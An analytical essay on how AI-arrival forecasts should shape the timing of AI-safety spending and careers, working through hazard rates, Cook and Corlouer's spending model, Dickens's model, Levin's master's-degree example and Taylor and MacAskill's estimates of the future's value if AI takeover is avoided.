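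That still points to a slowdown around 2028, but a milder one. Under the same tenfold assumption, going from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth lowers a 15% hazard only to about 10%. The drop to 4% would come later, once total spending levelled off.

The evidence on algorithms is harder to interpret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. If better algorithms caused this, a compute slowdown would matter less than Patel expected. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the simplest explanation is a one-time catch-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated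 research at once. A one-time catch-up would be good evidence for a high chance of arrival soon, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

A model driven only by compute also fits time horizons poorly. Whitfill and his co-authors found that OpenAI's compute and its time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. But Wiblin reports that horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, which is eightfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

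Overall, the evidence from 2026 makes the early peak larger and the drop after it less certain. Wiblin moved his own timelines about a year earlier but still saw "a very real chance" of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. Current methods might lack some crucial ability, or a shortage of compute for experiments might still slow automated research.

### Two views do not always make two peaks

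The compute argument explains why the yearly chance would fall, but a second peak would appear only if that chance later rose again, for example because a new approach to AI took 15 years to mature or funding recovered after a long crash. Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and a lognormal distribution has only one peak, with a long right tail. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model, likewise treats slower growth in compute and labour as a reason for a wide right tail.

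A forecaster who is unsure which of two views is right can also end up with a two-part distribution. Suppose she gives equal weight to an early view with a median of four years and a late view with a median of 20, both lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5. These are confident views, with two-thirds of the probability between 2.4 and 6.6 years in the early one and between 12 and 33 years in the late one.

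Even so, the combined distribution barely has a second peak. Its density reaches 11% a year around year 3, falls until about year 10 and then stays between 2.2% and 2.4% until year 16. On a graph this looks like one peak with a shoulder. If each view's distribution is wider, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, the second peak disappears.

For deciding when to spend, the hazard rate matters more than the shape of the density curve. With the narrower views, the hazard is about 13% around year 4, just under 5% around year 10 and 8% by year 20, so it dips clearly even though the density barely does. With the wider views, it falls from about 10% to 5% over the same period and does not recover. A forecaster who holds two views should therefore check how narrow each one is before planning around a period of low hazard between them.

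### Planning for the median

The two-peaked example, with half its probability in years 1 to 5 and half in years 11 to 31, does have a quiet period, from year 6 to year 10. A planner who aims for the median, year 8, prepares for a time when AI has no chance of arriving in this example.

Planning around the median arrival date leads to too little training. If AI were certain to arrive at year 8, five years of training would leave three years of work instead of eight, so training would be worthwhile only if it made someone 2.7 times as productive. Under the full distribution, training breaks even over a 30-year career if it makes someone 1.5 times as productive. Someone planning around the median would therefore turn down a programme that doubles productivity, even though it is a good choice.

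It also leads to too little direct work in the near term. Suppose a safety study helps equally at every arrival date but loses relevance at 10% a year. If a study that is fully relevant when AI arrives is worth 1, finishing it at the end of year 1 has an expected value of 0.49. Finishing at year 8 gives only 0.16, because there is a 50% chance that AI has already arrived, and otherwise it is at least three years away. Even finishing at year 11 is better than that, at 0.22.

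### Two good dates to spend

Rule two compares the hazard with the growth rate of unspent resources, and here it gives two candidates for the best spending date. With 10% growth, the candidates are the end of year 1, just before the hazard jumps, and year 21, when the hazard in the late peak reaches 10%.

| Growth of unspent resources | Value of one unit spent at the end of year 1 | Best date after the gap begins | Value at that date |
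|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.05 | Year 11 | 0.87 |
| 7% a year | 1.07 | Year 17 | 1.15 |
| 10% a year | 1.11 | Year 21 | 2.04 |

The values allow for the chance that AI arrives first. Year 17 becomes the better date to spend when the growth rate exceeds about 6.5%, so a donor who raises her estimate from 6% to 7% would move the whole budget from year 1 to year 17. Nobody can forecast returns that precisely over 17 years, so it would be unwise to let such a small difference decide when to spend it all.

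Diminishing returns remove this problem. Suppose the donor can spend only at the end of year 1 and at year 21, with 10% growth. The best division of the original fund depends on η, which measures how quickly returns diminish.

| η | Share for the end of year 1 | Share for year 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 (each doubling adds the same amount) | 80% | 20% |

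Under the stronger assumptions, most of the money goes to the early date because money spent then is certain to be in time and, if research never goes stale, also helps when AI arrives late. The money left for year 21 has only a 25% chance of being useful, but it has grown eightfold by then.

If the donor can spend in any year, the two dates become two peaks in a continuous spending schedule. With η at 0.7, spending rises by 14% a year until the end of year 1. As the hazard climbs, spending then falls, by 4% a year at first and by 21% a year by year 5. It grows by 14% a year again through the gap and peaks a second time at year 21.

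### Cook's study of a funder with two views

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, examined how much worse such a funder does if it acts on the wrong view. He extended the spending model he had built with Corlouer, using a short view with a median of 2027 and the Metaculus community's medium view, with a median of 2039. He suggested that the short view could be read as assuming that scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, and the medium view as assuming that AGI also needs more difficult insights. He gave the quartiles for different mixtures of the two views.

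| Weight on the short view | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Moving from certainty in the short view to even odds between the short and medium views shifts the median by three years but the 75th percentile by 11. These mixtures probably have one peak, because lognormals fitted to the two views peak within about two years of each other. The peaks are this close because the medium view has a substantial chance of early arrival as well as a long tail.

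Cook calculated the best spending schedule for each view, then tested both schedules under both views. He measured success by the chance that AGI goes well, after applying a discount rate. The table gives his results for medium difficulty. The money model sets yearly spending, and the capacity model sets how fast a community uses up the people and skills it has built.

| Model | Correct view | Success with the wrong schedule | Success with the right schedule | Gain Cook reports |
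|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 11.3% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 14.8% | 21.7% | 45% |

Cook's summary gives the opposite result, with a 40% gain for a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium view to the short view, and 20% for the reverse correction. He most likely swapped the two directions, because the detailed figures from both models contradict the summary, and he writes in his discussion that the largest gains go to people who are highly confident in short timelines but mistaken.

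The figures therefore support the conclusion that wrongly planning for early arrival costs more, though the percentages exaggerate the difference for money. In percentage points, the loss is 4.5 against 3.5. For capacity it is 6.9 against 2.1. A funder who had to choose one of the two money schedules should pick the short one only if she gave the short view more than a 56% chance. For capacity the threshold is 77%. (A schedule designed for her actual mixture would do at least as well as either.)

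These results depend on Cook's guesses for the model's inputs, and he expected the gains to be smaller in a more robust version. He also thought the community was spending far too slowly in 2022, even for the medium view. If he was right, moving towards the spending schedule for short timelines was worth more than the table suggests, and spending somewhat faster made sense whichever view was correct.

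Changing the weight on the short view by less than 10 percentage points brought little or no gain. Cook added that even a move from 40% to 60% made very little difference. This is expected, because small errors near the best schedule usually lose much less than large ones. If the loss grew with the square of the error, a 10-point mistake would lose a hundredth as much as a 100-point mistake, or about 0.35% instead of 35%. The money model is less smooth than that, and Cook found that a small increase in the weight could sometimes shift it sharply towards early spending. Still, a funder near even odds has little reason to pay for a slightly better estimate, while someone almost certain of one view has more to gain from checking it.

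### When the peaks involve different kinds of AI

The calculation that gave 75% of the fund to the early date assumes that early research also helps if AI arrives late. This may be wrong if the two peaks depend on different technologies. Patel doubted early arrival mainly because current models do not keep learning from experience as human employees do. He thought a solution might take until 2032, and that AI systems would then learn on the job and pool what they learned across all their copies. Safety tests before release would reveal less about a system that keeps changing afterwards, so some of today's methods might be of little use.

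If early research doesn't help when AI arrives late, each unit spent at the end of year 1 is worth half as much. With η at 0.7 and 10% growth, the early share of the fund falls from 75% to 53%. The true share is probably between these two figures, because some methods and many research skills should carry over. A funder can narrow the range by asking whether each project would still be useful for an AI that learned in a different way.

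## How the difficulty of the problem changes the effect of timelines

The timing rules assume that the first units of safety work achieve at least as much as later ones, which could be wrong if the problem is hard. A field that is far from a solution might double its effort and still have almost no chance of success if AI arrives in three years. A high probability of early arrival would then be a poor reason to spend early. Cook and Corlouer built the most complete published model that allows for this possibility.

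### Money, research and influence

A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends x on research, which covers technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and y on influence over the companies building AI. The rest of the money earns a return. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

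yearly change in money M = r × M − x − y

yearly change in research R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

yearly change in influence I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The return r starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on x and y produce diminishing returns, and the last term in the second and third lines is the loss of relevance over time. The factor I^0.3 makes influence cheaper for people who already have some. Competition makes it more expensive by lowering c, the influence that a given amount of spending buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer guessed that c had dropped to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually reach 0.02, making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

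Research and influence combine into "preparedness", A, which determines the chance of success, Q, if AGI arrives at that moment:

A = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(A − A₀)))

The first formula lets research and influence replace each other, but only in part. The second is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steepest at A₀, where success has an even chance, and flat again near certainty. The steepness is b. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over arrival dates, with a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes:

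sum, over all dates t, of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t)

Cook and Corlouer solve this with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. This method assigns each stock a "shadow price" at each date, which is how much one more unit would add to the final total. In the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved all add the same amount. The shadow price of research follows the same formula as in the timing model, except that m(t), the benefit of one more unit, now depends on the slope of the S-curve at t.

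That slope depends on everything the funder has spent by then, so the schedule has to be found numerically. The solver runs to 2100 and sometimes returns a schedule that is not the best one.

### Reaching the steep part of the curve

The slope of the S-curve is b × Q × (1 − Q). Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of difficulty by choosing the curve's steepness and what the chance of success would have been if AGI had arrived in 2022. The last two columns follow from their formula.

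| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Steepness b | Gain from one more unit of preparedness | Units needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.9 points | 5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

Suppose a funder can either spend everything now, which adds 20 units of preparedness no matter when AI arrives, or invest the money for ten years and then spend it, which adds 80. If AI arrives during those ten years, the invested money achieves nothing. In this invented example, preparedness does not fade.

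| Difficulty | Chance of success with 20 more units | With 80 more units | Spending now is better if the chance of arrival during the wait is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | Nearly 100% | 7% |
| Medium | 45% | Nearly 100% | 61% |
| Hard | 10% | 69% | 91% |

A funder who sees a 50% chance that AI arrives within the ten years should spend now if the problem is easy and wait if it is medium or hard. At 70%, she should also spend now if the problem is medium, but still wait if it is hard. A higher chance of early arrival therefore favors early spending only if that spending can reach the steep part of the curve.

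A bigger budget makes that easier. If the funder could add 60 units now or 240 later, the threshold for the hard problem would drop from 91% to 57%. The full model gives similar results. With the assumed budget of $4 billion, the discounted chance of success was 32%. With ten times as much money, it was 67%, and the best schedule was to spend much faster. With a tenth as much, it was 9%, and the funder did better to save and reach the steep part later. Leaving out Sam Bankman-Fried's lost fortune would cut the budget by about half and lower the chance of success to 22%.

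### Spending rates in nine cases

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timeline medians and three levels of difficulty. The table gives average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030 as a share of the funder's capital. The gain is the relative improvement in the discounted chance of success over a plan that spends 4% every year.

| Median arrival | Easy: spending | Gain | Medium: spending | Gain | Hard: spending | Gain |
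|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 38% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 18% | 12% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 2050 | 15% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

Moving the median from 2030 to 2050 lowers the spending rate by 10 percentage points if the problem is easy and by 30 if it is hard. A harder problem raises spending when the median is 2030 and lowers it when the median is later.

The S-curve probably explains this. If the problem is easy, the first units of preparedness help immediately, so steady spending is sensible under any of the three timelines. If it is hard, small amounts achieve little and the funder needs one large push. With a 2030 median, that push has to come immediately, whereas a later median leaves time to save for it. Cook and Corlouer largely agree on where on the curve to spend fast, but add that a funder who will stay on the flat part regardless should spend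 more steadily.

The hard column is the least reliable. The text also gives 6% for the 2040 median, and both 6.5% and 9% for 2050. If 6% and 9% were correct, a later median would raise spending. Similarly, the discussion of gains puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in the table.

The fastest recommended spending brings one of the smaller gains. With a hard problem and a 2030 median, the funder spends almost nine times as fast as under the 4% plan but improves the chance of success by only 12%, probably because it still can't reach most of the steep part.

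All of these rates apply to 2022, when a 2030 median was eight years away and AI risk funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. They supported Cook and Corlouer's conclusion that funders were then spending too slowly, but are not recommendations for 2026.

### The three timelines also differ in width

Cook and Corlouer entered a second date for each timeline, and those dates imply different widths, so the table does not show the effect of moving the median alone. The figures below come from fitting lognormals to their dates, counted from 2022.

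| Median | Second date entered | Log standard deviation | Likeliest year | Chance of arrival by 2030 | Same, if every width were 0.70 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% by 2027 | 0.70 | 2027 | 50% | 50% | 2042 |
| 2040 | 75% by 2060 | 1.11 | 2027 | 23% | 12% | 2096 |
| 2050 | 75% by 2075 | 0.95 | 2033 | 9% | 4% | 2116 |

The first two timelines have medians ten years apart but peak in the same year. The 2040 timeline is much wider than the first, and the extra width nearly doubles its probability of arrival by 2030. Its 90th percentile is more than half a century later than the first timeline's.

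More probability before 2030 is a reason to spend sooner, but a longer right tail is a reason to save, so the drop from 30% to 12% for a medium problem could understate or overstate the effect of the median alone. Moving the median from 2040 to 2050 has the same flaw, because the width shrinks too. If the width had stayed at 1.11, the chance of arrival by 2030 would have fallen from 23% to 13% rather than 9%.

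A fair test would run each median with the same set of widths. This would be easy because Cook and Corlouer published their code as a notebook that accepts any two dates. The table is good evidence that timelines and difficulty interact, but it cannot show which feature of the timelines matters.

### Betting on late or early arrival

Cook and Corlouer found that saving is only occasionally the best plan for a funder who expects AGI soon. The argument for saving is that nothing can be done in time if AGI does come soon, while the money will help if it comes late. This plan was best only when the chance of success was currently low but would rise steeply at a level of preparedness the funder could reach within a few decades. The discount rate also had to be low, and influence had to be either unimportant or slow to become more expensive.

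In their example, the median AI timeline is 2030, the current chance of success is 0.1%, and the steepness is 0.1. One more unit of preparedness adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, and reaching 50% would take 69 more units. Research can largely replace influence here, so the rising price of influence does little harm.

Spending fast can be the best plan even when AGI is probably decades away. This was true in an example where the median AGI date was 2050, the problem was of medium difficulty, and research was a poor substitute for influence. If success depends on influence, and influence either fades or becomes expensive quickly, the funder has to buy it early. That reasoning could apply even to someone who sees almost no chance of AGI in the next few years.

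### Why effort peaks after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer's second model concerns a community's capacity, K, which includes people, skills and trust. Each year the community uses up an amount x of it to produce direct work, C:

yearly change in K = r × K − x

yearly change in C = c × x^0.3 − 0.5 × C

Capacity grows 40% a year at first, slowing towards 20%. Direct work loses its value quickly, with 61% still useful after one year and 37% after two. The chance of success is again an S-shaped curve, this time in C. With a 2030 median, the best plan used up 5% to 10% of capacity a year, compared with at most about 3% for the later medians.

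In every case, use of capacity peaked after the most likely arrival date. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

The best date to plan direct work for is later than the likeliest date for AGI because the community's capacity keeps growing. Direct work fades, so it helps mainly if AGI arrives soon after the work is done. With constant returns, the value of saving a unit of capacity for use at date s is roughly proportional to p(s) × e^(gs), where p(s) is the probability density of AGI arriving at s and g is the growth rate minus the discount rate. Near the likeliest date, p(s) is roughly flat, so waiting another year gives the community about 20% more capacity at almost the same probability of arrival. Waiting stops being worthwhile when p(s) falls as fast as capacity grows.

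The commenter still had reason to be suspicious. With the 2040 timeline, p(s) never falls faster than about 6% a year, so under constant returns a community growing at 20% a year would wait forever. Diminishing returns and the flat top of the S-curve prevent this in the full model. But, as in Dickens's labour model, 20% annual growth is unlikely to last for decades. If growth levelled off sooner, the peak would move back towards the most likely date.

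### Late spending and other funders

Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how soon AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Spending 10% of the remaining money over a six-month warning raised the discounted chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand, which surprised them. They speculated that the alarm works like a larger budget.

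Philip Trammell, an economist who had built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, thought Cook and Corlouer's model was a good starting point but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. He noted that the modeled value of spending after the alarm depends on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer had lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 to represent poor returns to research in that period. For a funder spending $400 million, this reduces research output from 6.0 to 1.3 if money is measured in millions, as intended, but raises it from 0.76 to 0.96 if money is measured in billions.

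In *All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*, Cook replied that the main results leave out spending after an alarm and that the model uses units of millions. This answers the objection for the table of nine cases, but not for the 36% and 56% figures, whose size still depends on the choice of units.

Trammell's other objection was that the model has only one funder. Someone who controls part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. His own work treated it as a simple game, and he said this was part of the reason his conclusions differed. Cook agreed this was a fair point, but thought one funder was a good enough approximation because people working on AI risk share a goal.

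Both issues were central to a dispute in the summer of 2026. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, argues that philanthropists should spend most of their money once AI is rapidly improving itself. By then AI workers could replace scarce human staff, and investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold. In terms of the 2022 model, they expect excellent returns on spending after the alarm, whereas Cook and Corlouer assumed terrible ones.

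*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30–50% instead, arguing that organisations need calendar time to grow and that many future donors already hold AI shares. For example, a donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's giving might wait until it grows to $10 billion, but by then others might be giving $1 trillion a year.

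The reply's argument about other donors is stronger, since a return that everyone earns does not increase anyone's share of the total. The dispute over late spending is harder to settle. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up. If so, late money would buy much less preparedness than he hopes.

### Dickens's model of 2021

Michael Dickens published a simpler model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, a year before Cook and Corlouer's. In his model, a donor decides once a decade, for two centuries, how much capital to spend on safety research and how much to invest. AGI's arrival date and the total research spending needed to make it safe both follow lognormal distributions. If the donor has spent enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donor's benefit is the logarithm of the remaining capital.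 Otherwise the benefit is zero.

With a median around 2050, the donor's best spending rate peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a ten-year median, the best rate was 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. With a 100-year median, it was zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year. In the labour version, which is the same model with different inputs, the best schedule was only capacity-building until 2050.

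The peak for 2050 is well below the 10% that Cook and Corlouer found for a medium problem, partly because Dickens counted leftover money as valuable. If a donor has 1,000 units of capital, spending half of it lowers the logarithm of that capital by 10%, so the spending has to raise the chance of survival by at least 11% in relative terms to be worthwhile. With 10 units, the required increase is 43%. The choice of monetary unit also matters because it determines how bad extinction is compared with being poorer.

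A reader objected that money left over after AGI is trivial next to survival. Dickens replied that assuming leftover money has value made his conclusion stronger, since shorter timelines led to faster spending even when money had another use. His reply is a good defence of the direction of the effect, but the 3% and 5% rates are probably too low for someone who cares only about safety. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI, and he thinks this favours more aggressive donating.

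Dickens's model also has an S-curve, because the chance that a given total is enough rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve is steepest at the median requirement multiplied by e^(−s²), where s is the log standard deviation of the requirement. That point is at 78% of the median requirement if s is 0.5, and at 11% if s is 1.5. A donor therefore faces a long flat stretch only if they are confident that the problem is hard, and the argument for saving when the problem is hard depends on that confidence.

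### Schedules for an unknown difficulty

Cook later reran the 2022 model with probability distributions for nearly all its inputs, including difficulty. *Tristan Cook's Quick takes* gives the results from November 2022. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

These rates are lower than most in the table of nine cases, but the comparison is rough because a rate that has to last for decades cannot be as high as one the funder can cut later, and because the new runs used few samples. The new runs also included a fire alarm. Cook thought removing it would raise the spending rate, the reverse of what he and Corlouer had found in the main model. He remained confident that funders were spending too slowly. In March 2023, he wrote that his main reason was his AI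 timelines, and that he would almost certainly favour slower spending if he thought AGI was unlikely this century.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator who has to set rules for an AI developer before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and delay AI development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the final AI system about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. If safety research is as productive as the best guess, this takes at least 17 months with all of the developer's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months in total.

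If safety research is only half as productive as the best guess, it needs 34 months and no schedule can meet both limits. A small change in difficulty can therefore determine whether a fixed amount of time is enough. At the best-guess productivity, the optimal plan of the kind Gan studies starts with 7.5 months of safety research alone, then resumes development at the usual pace.

Gan also considers doing the research later, when better AI might make it more productive and the results would have less time to become outdated. The risk ceiling limits how long the developer can wait, because a late pause cannot undo a month in which the risk was already too high.

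## Weighting arrival dates by how much work can achieve

How much a unit of safety work achieves depends on both how hard the problem is and when transformative AI arrives, because the size of the field, the technology and the danger would all differ between 2028 and 2045. Leverage is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives on a particular date. A schedule should weight each date by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

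### Probability times leverage

The timing model already includes leverage as m(t), although its simplest version keeps m(t) constant. To let it vary, multiply the two at every date and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 100%:

q(t) = p(t) × m(t) ÷ (sum of p × m over all dates)

The reweighted distribution q(t) gives the share of the achievable benefit that depends on each arrival date, so it is not a forecast. Rules one and two apply to q(t) as before, except that the share of the benefit still to come replaces the survival probability.

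Sometimes the reweighting makes the distribution decline faster but keeps its shape. If the hazard is constant at 8.7% a year and leverage falls by 10% a year, the reweighted distribution has a constant hazard of 18.7% and a median of 3.7 years instead of eight.

Weighting by leverage changes a heavy-tailed forecast more. If leverage is proportional to 1/(8 + t), it halves by year 8 and drops to a third by year 16. In the heavy-tailed example, this weighting raises the share in the first three years from 27% to 47% and lowers the share after year 30 from 21% to 4%. The average time to arrival, which was infinite in the forecast, becomes eight years. Someone who believes in a very long tail can therefore still have good reason to plan mostly for the next decade.

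### A master's degree, weighed four ways

*Timelines to what?*, an essay published in June 2026, includes Trevor Levin's example of a master's degree. A student would study public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, then be 40% more effective than without the degree until the end of 2036. If AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033, the student achieves the same amount with or without the degree.

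Levin then spreads arrival over four periods that roughly match American presidential terms, and the degree comes out barely ahead. The margin is too small to rely on, because a slightly different curve could change which option wins. With a seven-year median and the same ten-year limit, the break-even multiplier is between 1.40 and 1.41 for a constant hazard, a uniform distribution and a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.

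The third step replaces the arrival date with the dates of the decisions that matter most. Levin thinks people have probably made some of these already. Others will come shortly before or after AI first poses a serious risk of extinction, and others later, when people decide what to use its abilities for. His figures come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the decisions' total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

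These dates are later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI capabilities. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice the share of decision importance he gives to that period. The later dates strengthen the case for taking the degree. A student who skips it can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance by 2036. A student who takes it misses the first 15 points but has 1.4 times as much influence over the next 45, which gives 1.4 × 45 = 63. The 40 points after 2036 are the same for both.

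Finally, Levin multiplies each period by an estimate of leverage.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Skipping the degree is now worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while taking it is still worth 63. Taking the degree was 5% better than skipping it, and is now 30% worse.

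The weights also change the distribution's shape. Before weighting, decision importance is almost flat until 2036, at 5% or 6% a year if the first period starts in June 2026. After weighting, it is 17% a year until the end of 2028 and then 6% or less. The midpoint moves from the end of 2034 to early 2030.

### How much early weight it takes

The degree loses if the weight on the period before 2029, w, is large enough that

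15w + 45 > 1.4 × 45

This requires w to be above 1.2, far less than the 3 that Levin uses. Under rule one, the break-even multiplier for the degree is 1 + w/3. It is 1.33 with no extra weight on the early period and 2 with Levin's weight, which means the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness. His weight of 1/3 on the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree gives no advantage by then.

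Levin warns that his weights may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He thinks the arguments for more extreme weights are about as good as those for milder ones. With probability left out, Cotton-Barratt's two models from 2015 imply early weights of 15 and 3, but for a boundary 20 years away.

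The threshold of 1.2 is also a little too low. It is based on all 15 points of early decision importance falling while the student is studying, but some of those decisions come before January 2027. If the 15 points are spread evenly from June 2026, the student misses 12 of them and the threshold rises to 1.5.

A bigger simplification is that each year's work affects only the decisions made that year. This suits someone advising officials, but a safety researcher's results can help for years. If work helped equally with every later decision, the degree would come out about 2% ahead without the leverage weights and about 12% behind with them. The weights still change which option is better, but the gap between the options is smaller.

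Levin says he will probably not go back to his master's degree after a four-year leave, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He says a degree is a fairly flexible investment, since it becomes useful if the early period passes without transformative AI. Research aimed at late arrival is riskier because researchers have to guess what the technology and the politics will look like.

### The value of the future after a takeover is avoided

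Five months before Levin's essay, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill had already disputed the idea that early arrival offers more leverage. Their note for Forethought leaves the probability of each date aside and separates two ways to improve the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

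Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes the same technology. Comparing arrival dates only by how much work reduces takeover risk therefore leaves out how much preventing a takeover would achieve at each date.

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, progress is fast and mostly driven by software, and governments have had little time to prepare. If it happens by the end of 2035, the leader is probably still American, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, perhaps after a slump. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

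Slower progress gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI advice, which should make the future better. But Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. If that happens, both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%, well above their figures for the United States. A later date also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen before more advanced AI helps prevent them.

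The authors combined these effects by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on no AI takeover and on none of the problems in the rows above occurring.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
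| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Good enough values" are ones that would lead to a near-best future after enough careful reflection. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of the chance that people with such values will be in charge differ by a factor of about four, but both are highest for 2035.

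Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives 1.29 on Taylor's estimates and 1.54 on MacAskill's, so reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as reducing it by 1.29 or 1.54 points in 2027. Someone working against takeover should therefore focus on 2027 if they can reduce the risk by at least that many points there for every point they could in 2035.

By the same calculation, preferring 2045 to 2035 requires a 93% or 58% larger reduction. The 93% figure should be 75%, because Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14.

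The 29% and 54% thresholds depend almost entirely on the table's third and fourth rows. If values and reflection were equally likely to go well in 2027 and 2035, the thresholds would drop to 4% and 6%. The estimates in these two rows are also among the least certain. Taylor calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill has particularly little confidence in the reflection row.

Both authors had expected later arrival to look better, mostly because early arrival seemed chaotic. They had not fully appreciated how much a Chinese lead would matter. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make the earliest date look best. Their main claim, that the calculation should include the value of the future, is conceptual and holds up better than their numbers.

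Their estimates do not rescue Levin's master's degree. If his weight of 3 measures only how much more a student can reduce takeover risk before 2029, adjusting for the value of the future lowers it to 2.3 with Taylor's figures and 1.9 with MacAskill's. Both are above the 1.2 at which the degree starts to lose, and above the stricter 1.5. (The dates do not match exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

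### Different weights for workers and funders

According to Forethought, researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start direct work immediately plausibly clear the thresholds. These people should focus on early arrival.

Taylor and MacAskill advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the field will probably be short of staff rather than money, and nobody can train enough people in time to spend tens of billions of dollars well. If it is automated around 2035, donors could have expanded organisations gradually. Progress would probably also be slower then, giving funders more time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans can still control.

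This is a less extreme version of MacAskill's later case for saving money until AI is improving itself. Both arguments are weaker because other donors' money grows too. The near-term shortage of people is the stronger part of this argument.

A third weighting applies to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, and the authors think avoiding takeover is more likely if AI arrives late. Suppose the chance of avoiding it is 60% for early arrival and 80% for late arrival. The same improvement is then worth a third more in expectation if AI arrives late.

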